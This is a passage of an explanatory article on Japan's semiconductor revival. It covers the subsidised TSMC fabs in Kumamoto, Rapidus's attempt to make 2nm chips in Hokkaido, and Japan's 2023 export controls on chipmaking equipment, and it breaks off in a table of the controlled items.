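# Japan's semiconductor revival, Rapidus and chip export controls on China

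## Japan's place in chipmaking and the TSMC plants in Kumamoto

Japan's semiconductor revival is a government programme, begun in 2021, to bring the manufacture of advanced computer chips back to the country. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) pays companies to build factories in Japan. Two of these factories are side by side in Kumamoto Prefecture, on the southern island of Kyushu. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs one and is building the other. METI also issues the licences that Japanese companies have needed since 2023 to export their more advanced chipmaking machines, a rule that mainly affects sales to China. Both policies matter for artificial intelligence because large AI systems run on advanced chips, which very few factories in the world can make.

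### From wafer to chip

Chips are made on wafers, polished discs of silicon that measure 300 millimetres (12 inches) across in modern factories. The factory, or fab, builds the circuits in layers, repeating much the same steps for each. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the resist through a mask, a kind of stencil. Developer washes away part of the resist, etching removes the uncovered film, and cleaning removes the residue. Inspection machines scan for defects between steps, because a fault in an early layer can ruin everything above it. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times and spends about three months in the fab. The finished chip may be a memory chip, which stores data, or a logic chip, such as a processor or AI accelerator, which computes.

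Lithography limits how small a chip's features can be. Most fabs print with deep-ultraviolet light (DUV). The best DUV machines shine the light through a layer of water to sharpen the image, a technique called immersion lithography. Extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV) has a far shorter wavelength and prints finer lines, but only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. A fab without EUV can partly make up the difference by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

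Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, as if it were a length, such as 28nm, 3nm or 2nm. A smaller number means denser and more efficient chips, but it no longer corresponds to any physical measurement. Japan's subsidy rules therefore use the spacing of the wires above the transistors instead. According to METI's *特定半導体生産施設整備等計画の概要* (2022), a summary of the first Kumamoto plan, these wires must be no more than 100 nanometres apart, centre to centre, at their tightest point, a limit that 28nm chips meet.

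TSMC is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that other companies design. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, has no chip factories (fabs) of its own and depends on TSMC. This concentration makes it possible to influence who can build powerful AI by controlling the chips it runs on or the machines that make them, an approach called compute governance. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, which they can hardly do with software. Japan is trying to gain such influence both by hosting fabs and by restricting what fabs elsewhere may buy.

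### From half the market to a tenth

Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3% in 1988 to 10.0% in 2019, according to 吳 (2026), in *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光*. In 1992, NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and other Japanese firms were among the world's ten largest chipmakers. By 2019, the memory maker Kioxia was the only Japanese firm left in the top ten.

Japan lost most of its chip business but kept a strong position in the equipment and materials that every chipmaker has to buy. Tokyo Electron sells machines for deposition, etching and resist coating, Screen for cleaning and Lasertec for inspection. Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO together supply about half the world's silicon wafers, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo is one of the main makers of resist. Because of this position, Japanese equipment makers' sales to China later became a diplomatic matter.

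There are two common explanations for the decline. The first is the 1986 agreement in which Japan, under American pressure over cheap exports, accepted price monitoring on its memory chips and promised to open its home market to foreign producers. The second is a change in how the industry works. Japanese electronics groups designed and made their own chips, while elsewhere the business split between companies that only designed chips and foundries that manufactured them. TSMC, a foundry, opened in 1987, just as Japan's share was nearing its peak.

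吳 treats both the trade agreement and the lack of a foundry as causes. The dates suggest that the lack of a foundry had the longer-lasting effect, since the agreement lapsed in 1996 and Japan's share kept falling for two decades afterwards. The agreement may still have done lasting damage by keeping memory prices high while South Korean producers were establishing themselves. But if the lack of a foundry was the larger problem, inviting one in at least addresses the right problem.

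METI published its chip strategy in June 2021 and revised it two years later. *半導体・デジタル産業戦略について* (2023), which explains the revision, cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the disruption from Shanghai's lockdown and continuing shortages of some chips. The strategy's first step is to secure production capacity in Japan as soon as possible, and TSMC's plants are part of that step. The second, which is riskier, is to develop next-generation chips with the United States, as the start-up Rapidus is doing. The third covers later technologies, such as chips that combine electronics with light.

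The target, according to METI's *半導体政策の動向* (2025), is for companies that make chips in Japan to reach more than ¥15 trillion in yearly sales by 2030, up from ¥5 trillion in 2020. The world market has been growing about as fast. In *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略* (2026), the industry association JEITA put it at ¥50 trillion in 2020 and expected it to reach $1 trillion, or about ¥151 trillion, in 2026, four years ahead of earlier forecasts. Sales of ¥15 trillion would be a tenth of the 2026 market, the same share Japan had in 2020. JEITA adds that the government now appears to be aiming for ¥40 trillion by 2040.

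The funding comes from several sources, and the headline figures measure different things. METI describes a framework of at least ¥10 trillion in public support for AI and chips up to fiscal 2030 (Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March). About ¥6 trillion is for subsidies and research contracts, and at least ¥4 trillion is for financial support such as equity and loan guarantees. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government approved a much larger sum in July 2026. Li (2026), in *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*, reported ¥370 trillion of investment in strategic industries through fiscal 2040. Yu (2026), in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*, gave the part for AI and chips as ¥101.6 trillion. These totals include private investment that the government hopes to attract, so they are not government budgets.

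### What METI pays for in Kumamoto

TSMC operates in Kumamoto through Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), a subsidiary with Japanese minority shareholders. METI's summary of the original plan for the second fab, *特定半導体生産施設整備等計画の概要* (2024), lists TSMC as holding about 86.5% of the shares, Sony's chip division 6.0%, the car-parts maker Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%. Sony needs logic chips for its image sensors, and Denso and Toyota need them for cars.

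The legal basis for the subsidies is a law on 5G networks, which parliament amended so that METI could support chip factories from March 2022. Once the minister has certified a company's plan, the company applies for the money to NEDO, a state agency for industrial technology. NEDO covers up to half the cost of building and equipping the fab and pays after the company has reported on its work. Its fund for these subsidies holds ¥2.17 trillion for fiscal 2022 to 2030, of which it had paid out about ¥831 billion by the end of fiscal 2025.

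By October 2025 METI had certified seven plans, for TSMC, Kioxia and the American memory maker Micron. TSMC can receive up to ¥476 billion for its first fab and up to ¥732 billion for its second. The total of ¥1.2 trillion is 56% of everything METI had promised under the law.

In return, METI required JASM to keep producing for at least ten years, with customers mainly in Japan. If chips run short, JASM must raise output by running its machines harder, and TSMC must discuss extra supply for Japanese customers in good faith if the government requests it. JASM also agreed to buy its wafers mainly from Japanese suppliers and to try to buy at least half of its indirect materials locally. It planned to employ about 1,700 people at each fab, about 1,200 of them recruited in the region.

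These terms are fairly soft. A duty to talk in good faith does not give anyone a right to the chips, and a promise to try to buy locally is hard to break. "Local" is also defined broadly. In the plan for the second fab, METI counts any company that does its processing in Japan, including foreign-owned ones. The ten-year commitment is more substantial, but the events of 2026 showed that it does not oblige TSMC to make the chips it first proposed.

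JASM opened the first fab on 24 February 2024 (DIGITIMES, *Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing, Inc. (JASM)*, 2026). METI certified the plan for the second fab the same day. The first fab began production that December, the month TSMC had named two and a half years earlier.

### The switch to 3nm

The second fab has had much more trouble getting started. TSMC postponed construction because local infrastructure could not cope, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's second Japanese fab reportedly delayed, mass production pushed to 2029* mentions traffic jams among the problems. Work began in October 2025. In December, a reporter told the minister at a press conference that most of the heavy machinery had left the site and residents feared a halt, according to METI's transcript. Asia Business Daily later confirmed that TSMC had suspended the work because demand for the planned 6nm to 12nm chips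 was weak.

On 5 February 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, met Takaichi and announced that the fab would make 3nm chips instead, which the Taipei Times (2026) called a triumph for her technology ambitions. According to Adnkronos' *TSMC to Mass-Produce 3-Nanometer Chips in Kumamoto*, a Jiji Press report, Wei told her that 3nm technology would form the foundation of Japan's AI business. Financial News (2026) put the new investment at about $17 billion, up from $12.2 billion under the earlier plan, excluding a line for older 40nm chips that METI did not subsidise. On 10 February reporters asked the METI minister, Ryosei Akazawa, whether the subsidy would also grow. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), he praised the plan's value for economic security but named no sum.

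METI approved the change on 16 October 2026. The details come from Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), a Taiwanese news agency report that draws on METI and the Japanese press. No company has made 3nm chips in Japan before.

| | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 55,000 wafers a month at 12-28nm | 48,000 wafers a month at 6-12nm |
| Plan approved in October 2026 | 45,000 wafers a month at 22-28nm | 6,000 wafers a month at 3nm (first phase) |
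| Start of production | December 2024 | December 2028 |
| Ceiling on aid | ¥476 billion | ¥732 billion, set for the original plan |

The second fab will thus produce an eighth of the volume METI agreed to support in 2024. METI attributes the cut to the move to higher-performance chips. Part of the reason is cost, because each 3nm wafer needs far more equipment. The original plan came to about $250,000 of investment per wafer of monthly capacity. Taiwan's government authorised 15,000 wafers a month in March, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026). If the $17 billion is for that capacity, the new figure is about $1.1 million.

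The 15,000 and 6,000 figures probably differ because the project has phases. METI has approved only the first phase, and TSMC intends to add capacity with further Japanese aid. Newtalk reports that the final size will depend on how much the government pays, and that METI has included the necessary funding in its budget request for fiscal 2027. TSMC is in a good bargaining position because Japan has a fab shell, a prime minister who has publicly welcomed the plan, and a first phase that looks small without a second.

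In a less conspicuous change, the first fab gives up 12nm and 16nm production. The two fabs' combined subsidised capacity falls from 103,000 wafers a month to 51,000, with nothing left between 3nm and 22nm. That middle range was a large part of the original idea. Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy* notes that Denso's arrival as a shareholder brought talk of automotive chips, when carmakers could not get enough of the older kinds. The shortage then passed, and TSMC shifted to meeting demand from AI.

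A wafer holds roughly 60 chips of the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one go, so 6,000 wafers a month would come to a little over four million such chips a year before defects. An advanced AI accelerator may use two of them. That output is plenty for Japan if its companies turn out to be the buyers, but it is a minor operation for TSMC, which started 3nm production in Taiwan in 2022. In October 2026, Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that the company would build another 3nm plant in Tainan, on top of those already planned. The Tainan plant should be running by mid-2028, some months before Kumamoto.

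### What Kyushu has gained

Chip production in Kyushu has risen by about 60% since TSMC announced its expansion there, and investment and hiring have also risen steeply. But *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* (Wang, 2026) found that local companies had received only a limited share of the spending.

According to METI, manufacturers in Kyushu raised their capital spending by 80.3% in fiscal 2023, against 13.2% nationwide, and by November 2024, 86 companies had announced plans to move to Kumamoto or expand there. Many of the large companies on METI's list for Kyushu, such as Sony, Tokyo Electron and SUMCO, are national firms. METI counted 52 investments by small and medium-sized companies between April 2021 and March 2025, worth a little over ¥84 billion in total. TSMC's first fab alone cost $8.6 billion, more than ten times as much.

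Kyushu Financial Group, a regional bank, estimated that the chip boom would bring Kumamoto ¥11.2 trillion in economic effects over ten years. METI often quotes this figure, but it combines gross sales and investment across the prefecture's whole electronic-device industry, including Sony's and Mitsubishi Electric's plants. The bank's estimate for the prefecture's actual output is half that, ¥5.6 trillion. More visibly, Kikuyo, the town that hosts JASM, has used the extra tax revenue to make lunches free in its eight primary and middle schools.

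JASM hopes to buy more from local suppliers. SemiMedia reports a goal of sourcing 60% of chip materials from Japanese suppliers by 2030, though these need not be in Kumamoto. Ruling-party officials in South Korea have held up Kumamoto as the example for a new chip cluster in their own country, according to *Seoul seeks Kumamoto's chip playbook, but Japan's model isn't easy to copy* (Wang, 2026).

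Earthquakes are also a risk to the region's plants. On 28 July 2026 an earthquake in the Kumamoto area reached 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale. JASM evacuated the first fab, and plants across Kyushu stopped work, according to Jiji Press' *Huge Kumamoto Quake Disrupts Chip Production in Kyushu* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) reported that TSMC's fab was back to normal within a week. TSMC said construction next door had not been set back, but Taiwan's economy minister mentioned a slight delay in SETN's *台積JASM二廠興建受大震影響？* (2026).

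The earthquake damage stayed small partly because JASM's lines were running at low utilization. TrendForce expected only minor wafer losses in *Kumamoto Quake Hits JASM Fab, Impact Limited* (2026). The spare capacity provides some insurance, since JASM could raise output in a shortage, which is what METI asked for. But low utilization is awkward for a plant that received public money because Japan supposedly lacked capacity.

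### The case for paying TSMC, and the know-how objection

The best argument for the Kumamoto policy is that TSMC can make the chips. No Japanese company had made logic chips nearly this advanced for years. TSMC delivered the first fab on schedule and carries the technical risk itself. Japanese buyers gain a source of chips that does not depend on shipping from Taiwan, and Japanese equipment and materials makers gain a demanding customer nearby.

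One objection to this is that Japan is paying for a building while the knowledge stays with TSMC. The certified plans support that objection to a surprising degree. METI required JASM to explain how it would guard technical information, and JASM responded with rules modelled on TSMC's own, which restrict access to computer systems and include dismissal among the penalties for leaks. The requirement is a sensible protection against theft by third countries, but it also makes Japan's subsidy conditional on keeping TSMC's methods secret, including from other Japanese chipmakers.

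Some knowledge will spread because more than a thousand local employees are learning to run a modern fab, and people change jobs. TSMC has also had a design centre in Japan since 2020 and, since 2021, a research centre that works with Japanese companies and the University of Tokyo on stacking and packaging chips. Wang (2026), in *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push*, sees that work deepening. However, operating a process is a different skill from developing one, and TSMC develops its new nodes in Taiwan.

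How much Japan's reliance on TSMC matters depends on what the money was for. The fabs are worth having as insurance against a blockade or a war around Taiwan, even if TSMC owns the process technology, although they would probably struggle if they lost contact with its engineers in Taiwan for long. They give Japan little control over who gets AI chips. The government could apply its export laws to chips leaving Kumamoto, but TSMC chooses its customers and could serve most of them from Taiwan. To have a say over the technology itself, Japan would need a company of its own that masters it. METI's *経済環境変化に応じた重要物資サプライチェーン強靱化支援事業（半導体）について* (2025) still showed a clear division of labour, with TSMC making 6nm chips in Japan and Rapidus making 2nm chips. TSMC has since moved to 3nm, which is only one generation behind 2nm.

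## Rapidus and the attempt to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido

Rapidus is a foundry that plans to make 2nm logic chips in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. Eight Japanese companies founded it in August 2022: Toyota, Sony, NTT, NEC, SoftBank, Denso, Kioxia and the bank MUFG. They risked little, since Rapidus says it raised ¥7.3 billion at its founding, less than the price of one EUV machine. SemiMedia's *IBM announces cooperation with Japanese chipmaker Rapidus* (2022) reported that the government offered ¥70 billion that November. The government has been its main funder since. Toyota, Sony and Denso also own shares in JASM, so they have another supplier in Japan if Rapidus fails.

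### What IBM supplies

Rapidus had no manufacturing process of its own, so it turned to IBM, which had announced a 2nm process in 2021. In December 2022 the two companies agreed to develop that process further (IBM, 2022). More than 150 Rapidus engineers worked at IBM's research site in Albany, New York, during 2023 and 2024, and about 80 later returned to Chitose to install and tune the process (Tom's Hardware, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026). Under a further agreement announced in June 2024, IBM also supplies technology for packaging, the step that joins several small chips (chiplets) into one product (IBM, 2024).

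Unlike the Kumamoto plant, Rapidus gives Japan engineers who know why the process works and may develop it further. But IBM no longer runs any chip plants, as heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* points out. IBM has made 2nm chips in a research laboratory but has never had to mass-produce them at a profit, so Rapidus has to learn how to do that by itself.

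### From flat transistors to stacked sheets

Japanese companies stopped developing new logic nodes at about 40nm, around 2010, when transistors were still flat. A transistor is a switch in which an electrode called the gate turns the current through a channel of silicon on and off. In a flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the channel. As chipmakers shortened the channel, the gate lost control of the silicon furthest from it, and current leaked through even when the switch was off.

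The industry's first solution was the FinFET, in which the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three of its sides. It then developed the gate-all-around transistor, in which the channel is a stack of very thin horizontal sheets and the gate wraps all the way around each one. This reduces leakage and lets the chip run at a lower voltage, but it is hard to build. Manufacturers must grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etch away the silicon-germanium from the side, and then fill the gaps, which are only a few nanometres high, with gate material.

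Samsung introduced gate-all-around transistors at 3nm, while TSMC waited until 2nm. Rapidus is therefore not far behind in adopting this transistor design, but its rivals had already made FinFETs for a decade and used EUV in production for years. Rapidus is trying to learn EUV production and gate-all-around manufacturing at the same time.

Rapidus also wants to process wafers one at a time at every step. Nearly all fabs do this for lithography and etching, but most treat wafers in large batches for some other steps, such as heating in a furnace. With single wafers, engineers can adjust the settings for one, measure the result and apply what they learn to the next, whereas a mistake in a batch can affect a hundred wafers at once. According to AEI, the extra data also helps to train AI models that improve production. Small orders move faster too, because no wafer has to wait for a batch to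 fill. The company's plan, summarised in METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, relies on this faster learning to make the chips good enough to attract customers by late 2027.

The drawback of single-wafer processing is lower throughput. A batch furnace that takes several hours to heat a hundred wafers averages only a few minutes for each. A fab that heats wafers one at a time therefore needs more machines to keep up, and each machine adds to the cost of a wafer. Single-wafer processing makes most sense while the process is still changing and orders are small. But Rapidus plans to grow from about 6,000 wafers a month, the same as the first phase of TSMC's 3nm plan in Kumamoto, to about 25,000 within a year. It needs that volume to bring its costs down, and its rivals' batch furnaces look better suited to production at that scale.

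Rapidus met its early milestones on time. ASML delivered the EUV machine in December 2024, and Rapidus made its first exposure on 1 April 2025, the month its pilot line started. In July 2025 the company showed working 2nm transistors. Its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many functional chips it had produced, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025).

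### How the money adds up

Published totals for state support range from ¥2.35 trillion to ¥2.9 trillion. Most are correct but count different things. The research figures below come from METI's April 2026 notice of additional support, *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定*, and the equity figures come from its February and June announcements.

| State support for Rapidus | ¥ billion |
|---|---|
| Chipmaking research, fiscal 2022-2025 | 1,542.0 |
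| Packaging research, fiscal 2024-2025 | 180.5 |
| Chipmaking research, fiscal 2026 | 514.1 |
| Packaging research, fiscal 2026 | 117.4 |
| *Research subtotal* | *2,354.0* |
| Equity, February 2026 | 100.0 |
| Equity, June 2026 | 150.0 |
| **Total** | **2,604.0** |

The total in the table matches the ¥2.6 trillion that the broadcaster NHK gave in June, as cited in TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* gives ¥2.454 trillion, a figure from April, when the state had bought only the first ¥100 billion of shares. Tom's Hardware's figure of about ¥2.9 trillion matches the table's total plus ¥300 billion of research aid that officials are considering for fiscal 2027. The research amounts are ceilings, so Rapidus may not have spent all of the money.

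Private investors have contributed far less than the state. Rapidus's equity reached ¥424.95 billion in June, according to 3D InCites (2026). The state provided ¥250 billion of this and private investors about ¥175 billion, made up of ¥7.3 billion from the founders and ¥167.6 billion that 32 companies, including Canon, Fujitsu, NTT, SoftBank and Sony, paid in February. The February round exceeded the ¥130 billion METI had expected, but the state still accounts for about 94% of all the money committed so far.

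Rapidus still needs much more money. METI's summary of the plan projects over ¥4 trillion of spending on 2nm and at least ¥3 trillion on 1.4nm and later nodes. Rapidus hopes to raise about ¥1 trillion of this from private shareholders, and has raised a little over a sixth of that so far. It also hopes to borrow more than ¥2 trillion with the help of government guarantees. METI decided to request another ¥150 billion for equity in Rapidus in the fiscal 2027 budget, according to Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* (2026).

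### Who controls the company

The government has paid for about 59% of Rapidus's shares but normally has only 11.5% of the votes. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus* lists the three classes of share the government holds. Ordinary voting shares make up just over ¥20 billion of the holding. Most of the rest carry no votes unless the business deteriorates. The government also has a golden share, which lets it veto major decisions such as share transfers and technology partnerships.

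Some sources say the state's votes can rise to 40% in a crisis and others say 60%, because the limit was set to increase with further investment. According to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*, it was 40% after the first investment in February and was due to reach 60% once the government put in another ¥150 billion. The government did so in June. These limits are close to the state's share of the equity, which was 36% in February and is 59% now.

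The state's stake in Rapidus will probably grow, because the government intends to build more facilities with public money in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and exchange them for shares. NEDO, the agency that pays for the research, already owns the fab's buildings and equipment and leases them to Rapidus. Rapidus is run day to day as a private company, but the public carries most of the financial risk.

### The missing memory

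In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Rapidus had still not made working SRAM cells, according to 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026). SRAM (static random-access memory) is the fast memory inside a processor that holds the data and instructions in current use. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Rapidus had needed working cells by the summer to begin mass production on time, and was now at least several months behind.

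The company had shown working transistors sixteen months earlier but could not yet make memory out of them. An SRAM cell usually consists of six transistors and stores one bit. Four of them form a loop that holds a 0 or a 1 for as long as the power is on, and the other two connect the loop to the wires that read and write it. The cell must keep its bit during a read but let a write change it, which requires the six transistors to have the right strengths relative to one another. A small error in the thickness of a sheet may ruin the cell even if the transistor still switches on and off.

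The fab then has to do this hundreds of millions of times on every chip. If each cell fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* cells on a chip work is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a chip with 300 million cells to have a 50% chance of working perfectly, no more than about one cell in 430 million can fail. Real chips include spare cells to replace faulty ones, which relaxes the requirement considerably, but spares don't help if the fab can't make a reliable cell.

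Heise online notes that a fab's first test runs typically involve small chips with simple SRAM cells. That makes the reported SRAM failure more worrying. 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Rapidus has also struggled with dust and particles in its clean room. METI's summary had already listed particle control among the main tasks for improving yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

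Rapidus replied that it was still aiming to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). According to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026), it called the details of its research confidential and pointed to an outside panel, commissioned by a government agency, that had found progress in September. DIGITIMES's *Rapidus社長明確表態 2奈米晶片最快2027年底量產* (2026) reported that Koike repeated the target on 13 November. None of this answers the question about SRAM. A company with working cells could say so without revealing secrets, and would have good reason to. Bloomberg's sources still thought Rapidus might well succeed eventually, perhaps after years of delay.

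### AI chips move to the back of the queue

The next setback became public on 3 December. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by the newspaper Nikkei that full-scale production of high-performance chips for AI data centres would not begin until fiscal 2028 or later. Rapidus still plans to start making standard chips, for products such as cars and robots, in the second half of fiscal 2027, but probably in small numbers.

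The delay stems from the process design kit, the set of files that a foundry gives to chip designers. It contains rules for what the foundry's machines can print, models of how its transistors behave, and ready-made building blocks. Designers use the kit to simulate a chip before it is made, and if the kit is wrong, the chip will probably fail. Rapidus released an early version for evaluation in December 2025 and planned to issue two full kits in fiscal 2026. It now expects the standard kit in early 2027 at the soonest and the high-performance one around 2028. Both use the same 2nm process, but the high-performance kit has a more complex circuit architecture. An executive told Nikkei that customers' demands kept growing.

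That explanation may be true, but it is convenient, because demanding customers reflect better on a foundry than a process that is not ready. The two problems are also hard to separate, since a foundry cannot write dependable models of memory cells it cannot yet make. Standard chips need SRAM too, so problems with SRAM could also delay them.

Starting with simpler chips makes sense for yield. In a common textbook model, the share of good chips is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the density of defects. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 61% of one-square-centimetre chips would work, but only 2% of eight-square-centimetre chips, which are close to the size of the largest AI processors. If Rapidus cut the defect density to 0.1, those shares would rise to 90% and 45%. A new fab can therefore sell small chips long before it can sell large ones. Rapidus has not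 published its yield.

However, the change reverses the commercial plan METI approved, in which Rapidus would win orders for AI data-centre chips first and expand into cars and robots afterwards. The large orders will probably be for the high-performance chips, so Nikkei expects the delay to make it harder for Rapidus to meet its targets of positive operating cash flow around fiscal 2029 and a stock-market listing around fiscal 2031.

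### Sixty conversations and no large order

Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies by April 2026 and had given rough price estimates to about ten, according to METI's progress report, *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). As of July, Tom's Hardware found no customer that had committed to a large order. In October Rapidus announced 17 partners that will help customers design chips, including the American software company Synopsys and India's Infosys. These firms help bring in customers but are not customers themselves. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital, told Reuters that the biggest question was still who would use the fab, according to 凤凰网's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026), a Chinese version of the Reuters report.

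The most promising customers already have ties to the project. The government will give Fujitsu and IBM Japan up to ¥76 billion to develop energy-efficient AI chips that Rapidus is expected to make, according to *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026). Fujitsu is a shareholder and IBM supplies the process. Their orders would give the fab useful practice, but investors would learn little from them about demand from companies that receive no subsidy to use Rapidus. Tenstorrent, a Canadian start-up that designs AI chips, agreed in 2023 to develop an accelerator with Rapidus, also as part of a state-funded project.

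An established chip designer's relationship with TSMC makes it difficult to switch to Rapidus. An executive at one potential customer told Reuters that his company could not move everything to Rapidus because it might be unable to return to TSMC if the partnership failed. A design made for one foundry's process design kit does not transfer to another's, so even a trial order with Rapidus means paying for much of the design work twice.

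Price is the other problem. Suppose a 2nm wafer sells for about $20,000. If Rapidus sold 25,000 a month, it would take in $6 billion a year, or roughly ¥960 billion. It would take more than four years of such sales to equal the investment in 2nm, even before paying for wages, materials and electricity. At the initial 6,000 wafers a month, yearly sales would be about ¥230 billion. Yield matters just as much to the buyer. With 60 large chips on a wafer, each working chip costs about $330 if all of them work and $1,100 if only 30% do. Rapidus could hardly charge more than TSMC for a wafer with fewer working chips, unless the customer needed them urgently.

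### A project that "cannot afford to fail"

When the government became a shareholder in February 2026, the METI minister, Ryosei Akazawa, called Rapidus a national endeavour that "cannot afford to fail", according to METI's transcript. He argued on economic security grounds that Rapidus, unlike the Kumamoto plants, would give Japan a leading-edge process under its own control.

Rapidus also has a decent commercial argument. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects TSMC to keep most of the market but sees an opening in the remaining 20% or so, where many customers are too small to get capacity from TSMC. Koike says one or two leading-edge foundries are far from enough. METI's summary of the plan forecasts that supply of 2nm chips will fall 10-30% short of demand in 2030. That estimate came from Rapidus, although METI says other analyses have reached similar results.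 A shortage is quite believable, since AI companies are buying all the chips they can get.

However, a shortage only helps a foundry that can deliver. TSMC started volume production at 2nm in late 2025, and Samsung makes 2nm chips too. Kazuyoshi Saito, an analyst at Iwai Securities, told Reuters that it is hard to run a fab around the clock with a stable yield, and that even Samsung had struggled. Rapidus has a single fab, and China's export restrictions on Japan may put some of its supplies at risk. It plans to start building a 1.4nm fab in 2027, before it has sold 2nm chips in volume.

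On present evidence, the critics seem right that Rapidus will miss its target for meaningful mass production, even if it ships some standard chips by March 2028. It is less clear whether the company can eventually succeed. Its working transistors are an achievement for a company founded in 2022, and 25,000 wafers a month would hold about 18 million of the largest chips a year before defects, four times the first phase of TSMC's 3nm line. At that output, the government's veto and shares would give it some say over a significant source of AI chips, though not before fiscal 2028.

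The government's language makes it harder to decide when to stop funding Rapidus. METI says that support for fiscal 2027 and 2028 will depend on strict monitoring and on how much private money Rapidus raises. But the ministry has also said that Rapidus must not fail, so it cannot easily threaten to withdraw. In October Akazawa said the government was ready to support Rapidus until it could pay its own way. One government official, referring to the Cool Japan Fund, an earlier state-backed investment vehicle that lost money, told Reuters that it would take ten years to know the outcome and that nobody could take responsibility for it.

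## Japan's 2023 export controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment

Since 23 July 2023, Japanese companies have needed METI's permission to export 23 kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States had already restricted exports to China in October 2022, covering advanced AI chips and equipment for fabs that make logic chips at 16nm or below or the denser kinds of memory. American toolmakers had to stop supplying those fabs, but their Japanese and Dutch competitors did not. Washington then asked Japan and the Netherlands to take similar steps, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

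The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* describes it as an agreement in principle to join the American effort. When METI announced its draft rule that March, the minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, denied that Japan was coordinating with the United States. But METI's summary of the final rule lists other countries' latest export controls among its considerations. CISTEC, a non-profit centre that advises Japanese exporters, supported the rule as cooperation among like-minded countries, and told the ministry it found the official explanation somewhat puzzling. Nishimura probably denied the coordination to avoid provoking Beijing.

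### How the ordinance works

Japan controls exports through the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. A cabinet order under the Act lists broad categories of goods, and a METI ordinance sets the exact specifications. METI could therefore add the 23 items by amending its own ordinance, without a vote in parliament.

Japan normally updates its export control list after talks in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on goods with military uses. All members must agree to any decision, and Russia is a member, so agreement there on the chipmaking equipment controls was unlikely. METI described the 2023 rule as a supplement to Wassenaar.

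The ordinance does not mention China and applies to every destination, but the type of licence depends on the destination. Exporters can use a bulk licence, which covers many shipments, for 42 countries and territories. These are the Wassenaar members other than Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Sales to about 160 other countries, including China, need individual licences. According to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), Nishimura said this was not an embargo. METI could approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use, and he expected the effect on companies to be limited.

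Japan's ordinance depends only on the machine's specifications, while American rules also depend on the buyer. Under the American rules, a machine that an old fab can import freely may need a licence if it is going to a fab that makes 7nm chips. CISTEC preferred Japan's approach because exporters can check a specification more easily than a customer's plans. However, this approach also means that an advanced Chinese fab can often buy Japanese machines that fall just short of the thresholds. METI keeps a separate list of foreign organisations whose purchases get extra scrutiny, which had about 110 Chinese entries by February 2025, according to *Japan plans to curb exports of chips and quantum-computing tech* (Negishi, 2025).

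### What is on the list

METI sorts the 23 items by manufacturing step. The last column gives the main Japanese suppliers for each step.

| Step | Items | Examples | Main Japanese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Removing residue and copper oxide in a vacuum | Screen, Tokyo Electron |
| Deposition | 11 | Films of cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium; layers of silicon-germanium | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric, Ulvac |
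| Annealing | 1 | Heating metal so that it flows into gaps in the wiring | Tokyo Electron |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners; machines that coat and develop EUV resist | Nikon, Tokyo Electron, Mitsui Chemicals |
| Etching | 3 | Removing silicon-germanium; cutting deep, narrow holes | Tokyo Electron, Hitachi High-Tech, Screen |
| Inspection | 1 | Checking EUV masks for defects | Lasertec |

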